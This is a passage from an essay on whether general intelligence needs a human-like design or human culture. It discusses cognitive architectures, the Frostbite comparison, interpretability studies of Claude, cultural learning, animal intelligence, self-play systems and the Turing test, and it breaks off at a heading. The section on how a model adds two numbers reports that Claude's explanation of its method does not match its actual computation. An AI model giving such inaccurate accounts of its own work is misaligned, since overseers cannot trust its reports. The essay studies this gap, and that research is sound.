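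Dietrich and colleagues reply that we don't know how human intelligence works either, whether we describe it as a procedure or as the activity of nerve cells. An engineer can copy only the parts that psychologists have identified, and those may not be the parts that matter. They also doubt that copying people would lead to general intelligence, because people have failed for generations to solve many social and political problems. That second doubt sets a very high standard, since a system could be generally intelligent and still fail to solve such problems.

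LLMs now handle a much wider range of tasks than Soar or ACT-R ever did, even though they were built without separate memories for facts and skills. If breadth of performance is a sign of progress towards general intelligence, this is strong evidence against the claim that engineers must start from a model of the human mind.

### Learning to play Frostbite

Lake and colleagues made a more modest case for learning from human minds, at a time when neural networks were already beating people at some video games. They did not propose a complete architecture. They listed "core ingredients" of human learning that the networks of the time mostly lacked:

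- Intuitive physics. Infants expect objects to persist, to be solid and to move along plausible paths.
- Intuitive psychology. Infants understand that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a video game can infer which objects are good from what the player goes after.
- Causal models. People explain what they see by its causes, so they can also imagine what would have happened otherwise.
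- Compositionality. People build new ideas out of parts that they already have, such as an unfamiliar letter out of familiar pen strokes.
- Learning to learn. Practice at earlier tasks makes related new ones quicker to pick up.

Their best-known example is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and bears, and must get inside before time runs out. The AI company DeepMind had trained a network called DQN on 49 Atari games, using only the screen images and the score. DQN reached human level or better on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead.

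The professional gamer in the comparison practiced Frostbite for about two hours. DQN trained for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but they also learned slowly. After two hours, the 83% version scored below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours. Two members of the research team matched or beat the professional's average after watching two minutes of expert video and playing for at most twenty minutes. This trial was small and informal, but the difference is so large that a more careful one would be unlikely to reverse it.

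People can also switch goals. Someone who has learned Frostbite can aim for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by just a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because DQN started from scratch, while the gamer brought years of experience to the game. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch. A 25-year-old gamer has been awake for roughly 146,000 hours, which is far more experience than DQN had, though almost none of it was of Frostbite. The comparison shows how much prior knowledge helps, but not that the knowledge has to be organised the way a human's is, and Lake and colleagues didn't claim that. They called AI research that takes nothing from human cognition "perfectly reasonable" and said their article had little bearing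 on it.

### Building structure in or learning it

DeepMind researchers accepted the list of ingredients but disagreed about how a machine should get them. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that a machine should learn its own internal models, with as little hand-engineering as possible.

Lake and two colleagues had written a program to learn unfamiliar handwritten characters from a single example. It treated each character as a series of pen strokes, an idea the programmers had supplied. Botvinick and colleagues said that the program depended on the designer's "pretraining", meaning the years in which the designer had learned about handwriting. They also doubted that the approach would extend to other subjects. Programmers can draw on the mature sciences of physics and psychology, but nobody could write down a comparably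 detailed model of Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

They were willing to build in very general assumptions. For example, designers often build image-recognition networks on the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each position. This assumption is as true for a machine as for a person.

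Lake and colleagues had said they were neutral on whether the ingredients were innate or learned, so the two groups disagreed mainly about strategy. But the strategy affects how human-like the resulting system will be. Botvinick and colleagues argued that an internal model is valuable because it helps a system act, and that it only needs to be accurate enough to do that. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is accurate enough for most everyday purposes but not for particle physics. A machine that learns its own models for its own tasks could therefore have all five ingredients in a form that no person would recognise.

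### What has held up

LLMs have mostly supported the preference for learned structure, since nobody wrote a theory of physics or psychology into the transformer. There is also direct evidence that networks can learn a model of what their data describes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on Anthropic's research, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen of a language model trained on written records of chess games. The records listed only moves, such as "e4 e5", but Karvonen found a representation of the whole board and an estimate of the opponent's strength inside the network.

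Lake and colleagues were right that prior knowledge is the key to learning new tasks quickly. A current LLM can attempt a game from a written description and change its goal on request because it has already been trained on a huge amount of text. DQN had to learn each game from scratch, including how to interpret the screen. Their prediction that future networks would look very different has proved less accurate, if they meant that engineers would have to build in human ingredients one by one.

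LLMs are still weak at learning from a few examples, at least on some tasks. Mondorf and colleagues generated new puzzles with three examples each, and the best of the openly available models they tested solved every test grid in fewer than a quarter of them. The larger commercial models may do better. Even so, an LLM reads far more text in training than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it has more total experience than a person, whereas DQN had less than the gamer.

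The other gap is lasting memory. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a conversation with Claude doesn't change the long-term connections in its network, so Claude keeps no memory of it. Developers can save notes and supply them later, which works for facts such as a customer's address. It is less clear that notes can replace what a person gains from practising a skill for a month. A test in which every question starts afresh won't detect this gap. The examiner would have to teach the system something on Monday, give it other work, and check on Friday what it had kept and whether it had improved.

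These weaknesses are a reason to improve learning and memory, but not necessarily to make them human-like. The alien's memory, which keeps everything, would fix the second weakness better than a human memory would.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, and three colleagues argue for a different kind of design in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They think AI should aim to learn new tasks quickly and should exceed people at the tasks that matter. They say such a system needs strong assumptions about the world, and they propose giving it a world model and having it learn general knowledge through self-supervised learning.

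A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A robot with a good world model could work out how to carry an unfamiliar tray through a narrow doorway before moving. In self-supervised learning, a system predicts one part of its data from another, such as the next moment of a video from earlier moments, so people don't have to label the data first.

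The argument for strong assumptions rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method that learns quickly must therefore suit the problems it will face, and it will do worse on others. This supports building a system around the regularities of the world, but many of these, such as the way dropped objects fall, have nothing to do with people.

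LeCun and his colleagues want a better design for AI, but they reject a human one as the goal. They deny that human intelligence is general, and they call mimicking humans "far too limited a goal" for AI. They still agree with Lake and colleagues on a good deal, since intuitive physics is a kind of world model, but they disagree about whether AI should imitate the human version.

The case for world models doesn't by itself count against LLMs. Predicting the next word is self-supervised learning, and the chess study shows that a network can learn a model of the board from text alone. But chess is an easy case, because a board has 64 squares and every move changes it in a definite way. Written descriptions of kitchens leave out most of what happens there, since readers already know how a full saucepan behaves when tilted. A system that learns from video or from its own movements might therefore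 learn a better model of a kitchen than an LLM does. Engineers can test this by comparing how well the two kinds of system plan tasks in a kitchen.

### How a model adds two numbers

Even if engineers didn't copy the human mind, training might have produced something similar. Anthropic researchers have looked for such similarities by tracing what happens inside their own models.

In 2025 a team that included Jack Lindsey and Wes Gurnee studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations. One estimates that the sum is somewhere in the nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

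ACT-R would do this differently, with one rule acting at a time. The method still has something in common with human arithmetic, because people sometimes check a sum by its rough size and its last digit. Text that explains addition nearly always describes carrying, so a model that learns from text will tend to describe carrying too, whatever method it uses. An examiner who took that explanation as a report of the model's method would wrongly conclude that it adds the way schoolchildren do.

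Dehaene and Naccache note that people also give false accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of two photographs, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and many then explain why they chose the one they were handed. So a mismatch between method and explanation doesn't distinguish LLMs from people, and it means we can't establish how either works by asking.

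### A workspace in Claude

Anthropic's most detailed comparison with a theory of the human mind, published in July 2026, drew on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. Most of what a brain does, such as keeping the body upright or recognising a face, happens without our noticing. In Baars's theory, separate specialised processes do this work, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it. We can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory in which they proposed which nerve cells might do this.

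Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They first searched for ideas that the model was in a position to put into words. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers represents what the network has worked out so far. The researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would alter the words the model produces then or later. In symbols, if h is the list at some layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, they calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂h_final/∂h. They averaged it over a thousand passages to remove effects specific to one context. Combined with the model's vocabulary, the average gives a pattern of activity for each word that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word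 at some point. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the network's activity that can be built from a few of these patterns the "J-space".

The patterns prepare the model to speak, but the model also uses them for reasoning steps it doesn't write out. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed to match the new idea 70% of the time.

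According to the theory, once an idea is in the workspace, many different processes should be able to use it. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed correctly. Over a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. That is well short of what a perfect shared workspace would give. The swap failed more often for ideas whose patterns were weak to begin with, especially number words. The method may also miss ideas that no single word expresses.

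Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude said the language was French and that its word for hello was "Bonjour", but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Removing the strongest J-space patterns brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a review was positive. The removal also hurt Claude's performance on mathematical word problems much less when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to keep them in the J-space.

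The table compares the J-space with the human workspace as the theory describes it.

| Feature | Human workspace | J-space in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Report and deliberate reasoning | Report and reasoning with unspoken steps |
| Capacity | Three or four items by most estimates of working memory | About 25 word patterns, which seem to form about six distinct ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none | A sharp switch about 38% of the way through the layers, in a test with ambiguous words |
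| Upkeep | Loops of activity between brain areas | A single pass through the layers for each word, after which the model can reread what it wrote |
| Earlier contents | Fade within seconds | Remain available through attention to earlier text |
| Format | Words, images and planned movements | Patterns tied to words, as far as the method can detect |

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", though they also stress the differences. They are not entirely independent of the work. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited their response, and their theory inspired much of the research. Dehaene also used Claude to help draft the response. But they proposed further tests that could have weakened the comparison. In people, linking two events across a gap of a second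 or two seems to require awareness. Lindsey suggested an equivalent test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. In preliminary results, removing J-space patterns made Claude worse at predicting the last word across long gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. Anthropic has also released its code and a version of the lens for openly available models, so other researchers can check the method.

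The study doesn't establish that Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post about the result, notes that the result doesn't show that Claude lacks them either. The study also doesn't establish that general intelligence needs a workspace. Removing the J-space patterns shows that Claude relies on them for certain tasks, but a system with a different design might not need them, just as jets fly without the propellers that early aeroplanes needed.

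### A general need or a human inheritance

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, one that both brains and machines arrive at. A plausible engineering reason is that it is efficient to record a result once, in a format that every later process can read. For example, a system that has worked out that a question is about France may need that result to find the country's capital, currency or language. If this is why brains and machines both have workspaces, the alien probably has one too.

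However, LLMs did not develop independently of people. They learn from human text, in which people write down the thoughts they can put into words, usually one after another in an order a reader can follow. A network that learns to predict such text might come to organise its own processing around ideas it can put into words because its data is organised that way. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Assistant training therefore can't have created the workspace, but human text could have.

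The verbal format may have a simpler cause. Gurnee and colleagues note that an LLM can act only by producing words, and mostly receives them too, so words are a convenient form for its intermediate results. They predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. The method also favours words, because it detects patterns that lead to particular words and would miss a workspace unrelated to speech.

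The chess model shows how the demands of a task and the people who produced the data can both shape one network. The model has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, no matter who is playing. It also estimates a player's strength, which is useful only because the games came from players who differed in strength. Claude's workspace could reflect either influence.

Researchers could test this by training a network on material that no person wrote, such as simulated physical events, and giving it problems that require several steps and new combinations of ideas. They could then use a method that doesn't depend on words to look for a workspace. Finding one would be much better evidence that general intelligence needs a workspace. If the network solved a wide range of problems without one, a workspace would not be necessary for that range. Until somebody does this, LLMs don't give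 us a second, independent example of general intelligence. Even if every capable system turned out to have a workspace, that would only establish a need for somewhere to share intermediate results, which the alien could have without human limits on short-term memory.

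## Does general intelligence require a human culture?

Claude's workspace may owe its form to the human text Claude learned from, and the same could be true of much else in an LLM. Nobody knows whether a system could become generally intelligent without drawing on a human society. People who think it couldn't may mean that general intelligence needs the content of some human culture, such as its stories, recipes and multiplication tables, or only that it needs cultural learning, possibly from teachers who aren't human.

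Both claims are about what general intelligence needs in practice. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the sociologist Harry Collins tied intelligence to a shared culture for other reasons, which matter most for tests based on conversation.

### Explorers who starved

In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. Henrich (2016) recounts in *The Secret of Our Success* that they couldn't fish or hunt well enough to feed themselves, so they lived on fish that the local Yandruwandha people gave them and on nardoo, a fern they had seen the Yandruwandha prepare. Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the nutrients in food. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the three men were full but starving. The Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground the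 flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less harmful. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd tells a similar story about Sir John Franklin, who sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit had raised children for centuries.

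The explorers lacked what earlier generations in these places had found out, but there is no reason to think they were less intelligent than the people who lived there. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, note that in the last 60,000 years humans have spread over a wider range than any other land species. They argue that no individual is clever enough to work out how to survive in even one of the habitats in that range. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information over generations, and that larger, more diverse and better-connected groups innovate faster. They reject the assumption that inventions come from the raw power of individual minds, which they call the "myth of the heroic brain".

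Nardoo illustrates why a clever individual might fail. The harm builds up slowly, so somebody who skips the roasting gets no immediate warning. Several steps each remove part of the danger, so it is also hard to tell which ones matter. This would be a problem for any learner that can be poisoned, human or not.

These stories are much better evidence that people need cultural learning than that they need any particular cultural content. Burke and Wills had plenty of culture, but it didn't help them survive. Henrich and Boyd also chose cases in which the explorers failed, so we can't use the stories to estimate how often strangers survive.

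### Thinking skills that people pass on

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) makes the more radical claim that culture gives us some of our ways of thinking, as well as the facts and techniques that most people would agree it provides. Her "cognitive gadgets" include imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people believe and want). She thinks that cultural evolution shaped these abilities, and that each child builds them out of more general mental processes by interacting with people who already have them.

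Reading is the easiest mental ability to accept as a product of culture. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read, yet practised readers recognise words quickly and effortlessly. *Précis of cognitive gadgets* lists literacy as one of the cognitive gadgets that have spread through human populations, and says that other gadgets have died out.

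Heyes still gives genes a role. *The cultural evolution of teaching*, which applies the idea to the ability to teach, describes a "genetic starter kit". Compared with other apes, humans are born more tolerant of others, more attentive to them, and better at learning associations and controlling their own behaviour. The kit helps children learn from others about everything from foraging to language, but contains no specific programme for teaching.

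Critics dispute how Heyes interprets twin studies and the evidence on whether people inherit imitation and mindreading genetically. Young children seem very ready to copy. If an adult taps a box before opening it, they will tap it too, even though the tapping does nothing. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* accepts that findings like this show a predisposition to learn from others, but argues that most of the research wasn't designed to identify the mental adaptations behind it. The two sides agree that humans depend on cultural learning but disagree about how humans became so good at it.

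If Heyes is right, a person who grew up alone would lack information and might also lack some of the mental tools that psychologists treat as part of intelligence.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared apes with children too young for school to have made much difference. They tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. All three groups did the same sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours in total.

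Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, or reaching a reward with a stick. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else do it. The children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, but only on the social tasks if humans are specially equipped to learn from their group.

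The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65 | 40 | 36 |

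The overall pattern clearly favours the second hypothesis. But a third of the social score comes from learning from a demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to about 20, which is still large.

Chimpanzees and children scored equally on causality overall, but they did well on different tasks. When the task was to use the stick, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. The children did better on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be a general one to understand causes that can't be seen, such as other people's thoughts.

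Later studies gave similar tests to other species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, were surprised to find that 18 macaques and baboons performed much as the apes had. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a comparable result for ravens. These skills may be widespread among animals, or the tasks may be too coarse to separate species that differ a lot, in which case the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on physical tasks are less informative than they look.

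The experiment can't settle the argument between Heyes and her critics either. The children had been talking for about a year and learning from adults since birth, so their social skills could be inborn, learned or both. Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills, but nobody could ethically test that directly.

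### What a year of school adds

Researchers can measure the effect of school, one part of culture, because similar children sometimes get different amounts of it due to laws or their birthdays. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a comparison of more than 100,000 men who took an intelligence test on entering military service at 19. Each extra year of school added an estimated 3.7 IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

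A meta-analysis of 42 data sets, with over 600,000 people, found gains of roughly one to five IQ points per year of education, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. The gain was 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether the gain from higher education is real, because the studies behind that estimate used a weaker design.

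Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling did more than teach facts and words that appear on tests. It also improved working memory and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But gains on several kinds of test do not necessarily reflect a gain in one general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined people who took tests at 11 and again at 70, and found that gains in specific skills explained the data better than a gain in general ability did.

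All these studies compare people with more schooling to people with less. Even those who left school early had a language, a family and neighbours to learn from, so we can't use a gain of a few IQ points per year of schooling to estimate what someone would be like with no culture.

The evidence strongly suggests that human intelligence depends on learning from others. It is weaker evidence about other minds, because people have particular reasons to depend on others. A person lives for a few decades, forgets most of what happens, and can't copy what she knows directly into a child's brain, so her discoveries can outlast her only if she teaches them. A being that lived for ten thousand years and forgot nothing could build up a great deal of knowledge alone, though learning from others would still save it time and perhaps prevent dangerous mistakes, such as eating something poisonous.

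### General intelligence in animals

Some researchers think, on statistical evidence, that general intelligence exists in animals without human culture. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the single dimension that captures most of this shared variation the general factor. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, concluded that studies of rodents and non-human primates were consistent with general intelligence in those animals, though they wanted further tests of whether the general factor measures it.

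The best-known results come from mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that in a series of mouse experiments with five learning tasks, one factor accounted for 38% to 43% of the variation in performance. In people, one factor accounts for about half.

These percentages look similar, but they depend on the number of tests. Suppose that there are k tests and that every pair has the same correlation, r. The first component, in the usual method for finding one, then accounts for this share of the variation:

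(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five unrelated tests, r is zero and the share is still 20%. A share of 38% to 43% requires a correlation of only about 0.23 to 0.29. In a human battery of 15 tests, a share of 50% requires a correlation of about 0.46. The mouse results therefore suggest that abilities do tend to go together in mice, but noticeably less than in humans.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, found that 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests averaged 0.185. At that level, an animal's score on one test explains about 3% of the variation in its score on another. They called this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

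Studies of primates disagree partly because some compare species and others compare individuals. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier analysis in which a single factor explained about 85% of the variation among 24 genera of primates. The paper's own study used individual results from 99 animals of seven species on 17 tasks. Differences between species explained 17% of the variation, and so did skills specific to one domain, such as memory or self-control. Differences between individuals explained little. Results within single species are also mixed. Researchers found a general factor in 22 tamarins, for example, but one factor wasn't enough to describe the chimpanzees in another study.

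The choice of tasks can change the answer too. Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons and found a general factor only when they left out the reaction-time task. Even when a factor appears, its cause is uncertain. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the possibility that animals' scores on different tasks correlate because many tasks reward learning by association, while people are more likely to look for rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further evidence supports a stronger interpretation.

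A clear general factor would still not establish general intelligence in the sense of competence across many kinds of task, because the factor describes how individuals differ from one another. If some laboratory mice fell ill and did badly on every task, the whole group's scores would show a strong general factor, even though no mouse had become more versatile.

Most of these animals don't learn alone either. Burkart and colleagues think the evidence favours a cultural explanation of general intelligence in animals as well, because young animals learn many of their skills with help from others. An octopus is a better example of a solitary learner. Its mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, and it explores, hunts and solves problems largely by itself. This is good evidence that flexible behaviour doesn't need cultural learning. But an octopus can't do mathematics or design a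 bridge, so it doesn't show how far a mind could get without cultural learning.

### Learning chess from nobody

A machine has come much closer to human expertise without learning from people, at least in board games. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. They gave it the rules but no human games or advice.

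AlphaZero began by playing at random. For each position, its network estimated who would win and which moves were worth considering. A search procedure used these estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the results of the search and of the game, which made the next search better. AlphaZero learned chess from about 44 million such games. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

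In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network represented many concepts that human players use, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, though nobody had taught it them. Some of what looks like human chess culture is evidently a response to the game itself, and any strong player might rediscover it.

AlphaZero's network also contained concepts that were new to people. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched it for ideas that were uncommon in human games but that another program could learn from examples. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kinds. The sample was small, and practice may have contributed to the improvement, but the experiment suggests that people can understand at least some knowledge that developed entirely outside their culture.

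AlphaZero shows that expertise does not always need human examples, but chess is unusually well suited to learning alone. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains why with Herbert Simon's notion of a well-structured problem, which has a definite test for a solution, a known set of situations and a known set of moves. Chess also has no hidden information, and a computer can simulate it perfectly.

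The water dispute between two towns has none of these features. Nobody can list all the possible agreements, the towns may disagree about what would count as a good one, and it might take twenty years to find out whether an agreement worked. An adviser can't try 44 million settlements and learn from the failures. The learning method was fairly general, but even within board games DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

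### Roitblat's "anthropogenic debt"

Today's general systems are LLMs, and unlike AlphaZero, every leading one began by learning from an enormous amount of human text, which contains proofs, arguments, jokes and instructions as well as facts. LLMs are therefore poor evidence that general intelligence is possible without human culture, but their training doesn't show that they need human culture in any deeper sense.

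A system may depend on culture for its origin, because it got its abilities from people's writing, or by nature, because it can only rearrange what people have written. A stone arch often depends on a wooden frame for its origin, since the frame supports it until the last stone is in place, but the arch still stands when the builders take the frame away. To find out whether an LLM depends on culture only for its origin, we would have to see whether it can go on to learn and discover things that its training text doesn't contain.

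Roitblat argues that current models carry an "anthropogenic debt", because people do most of the work that we credit to the machine. Human contributions include the training data, the layout of the network, the training task, the choice of problems, the feedback and the prompts. He says the machine only adjusts its parameters. He cites a study that compared doctors with an LLM working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time developing the LLM's prompt, and he thinks the prompt supplied much of the intelligence.

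Roitblat illustrates what is missing with a puzzle. The task is to use 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements one by one could take a very long time. But the removed corners are the same colour, and every domino must cover one square of each colour, so no arrangement works. Roitblat says that current models can repeat this solution because people have written about it, but couldn't find a similar insight for a problem that nobody had solved.

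His list mixes different kinds of dependence. A person doesn't choose the layout of her brain or invent her native language, and teachers set most of her early problems, yet we still consider the intelligence hers rather than evolution's or her teachers'. The fact that training makes simple parameter adjustments also doesn't imply that the trained system can do only simple things. The prediction about insight is more useful because we can test it, and it has not held up well. Chen and colleagues count gold-medal performance at olympiads among the achievements of LLMs, and olympiad problems are new each year and often require an insight like the one about colours.

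Roitblat is more convincing when he says that general intelligence includes deciding what the problem is. A system doesn't have to do this if the test supplies a clear question and a marking scheme. The examiner could instead give the system a vague complaint from the two towns and see whether it works out what to ask.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Silver and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton also see dependence on human data as a limit, but they expect engineers to overcome it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that imitates people can become competent at many things but is unlikely to go far beyond human knowledge, and may inherit human mistakes. A system that had learned to reason from people a few thousand years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To correct this, it would have had to make predictions,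 act and observe the results, since further imitation would not have helped.

Silver and Sutton propose that future systems should learn continuously from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep as well as from an expert's opinion of its advice. The user would still choose the goal, so they want to replace much of the human data but not all human influence. Roitblat could fairly reply that choosing what to measure is a large part of solving a problem like the water dispute.

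Several results from 2025 and 2026 show how much human input researchers can now remove. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in 2025 that their program Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without watching anyone play. Collecting diamonds takes a long sequence of steps, such as gathering wood and making tools, in a world that is different each time. Dreamer learned a model of the game and practised inside it, which is close to what LeCun recommends.

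Other teams started with LLMs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it human examples of step-by-step reasoning. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 16% to above 70%. Its reasoning was sometimes hard to read and switched between languages, perhaps because it was not rewarded for being easy to follow. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues also did without human-written questions. Their model made up its own programming problems, tried to solve them, and checked the answers by running the code. It did slightly better on average than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

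| System | What it learned without | Human input that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Human games | The rules, the search method and winning as the goal |
| Dreamer | Human play or text | The game and rewards for steps on the way to a diamond |
| R1-Zero | Worked examples of reasoning in its reward-based training | Earlier training on human text, and questions with known answers |
| *Absolute Zero* | Human questions in its later training | Earlier training on human text, and instructions for inventing problems |
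| Mondorf and colleagues' small network | Human text | Sixteen concepts and a program to generate the puzzles |

The systems in the table that never saw human text can each do only a narrow range of things. The two that can do a wide range of things both started from human text, and they taught themselves mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. No one has yet built a system that is as broad as an LLM and learned without human examples, as AlphaZero did.

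This could be because human culture is necessary, or only because text is by far the easiest source of broad knowledge to obtain and developers have had little reason to do without it. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train a group of systems in a rich simulated world with no human text, let them learn from one another, and see what range of new problems they could solve. They could then repeat the training with each system on its own. If the groups became broadly capable and the isolated systems didn't, that would be good evidence that general intelligence needs cultural learning but not human culture.

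## Does the Turing test measure intelligence or likeness to people?

If somebody ran this experiment and one of the groups became broadly capable without ever seeing a human sentence, an examiner would still have to find that out. The examiner might need shared culture to recognize general intelligence, even if nobody needs it to define or build an intelligent system. The Turing test, the oldest in the field, relies heavily on shared culture because a machine passes it by seeming to be a person.

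### The game and its pass mark

Turing adapted his test from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing proposed giving the man's part to a machine and asking whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as when a man played. This replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless" to deserve discussion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Turing Test*).

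Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford point out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that Turing's proposal, taken literally, requires the machine to pretend to be a woman. The interrogator would be looking for differences between women and men, and might never suspect a machine. Almost everyone now plays a simpler version, in which the interrogator knows she is comparing a machine with a person.

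Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. If this is the pass mark, a machine has to fool the interrogator only 30% of the time. A stricter standard is 50%, where the interrogator does no better than chance.

### French's seagulls

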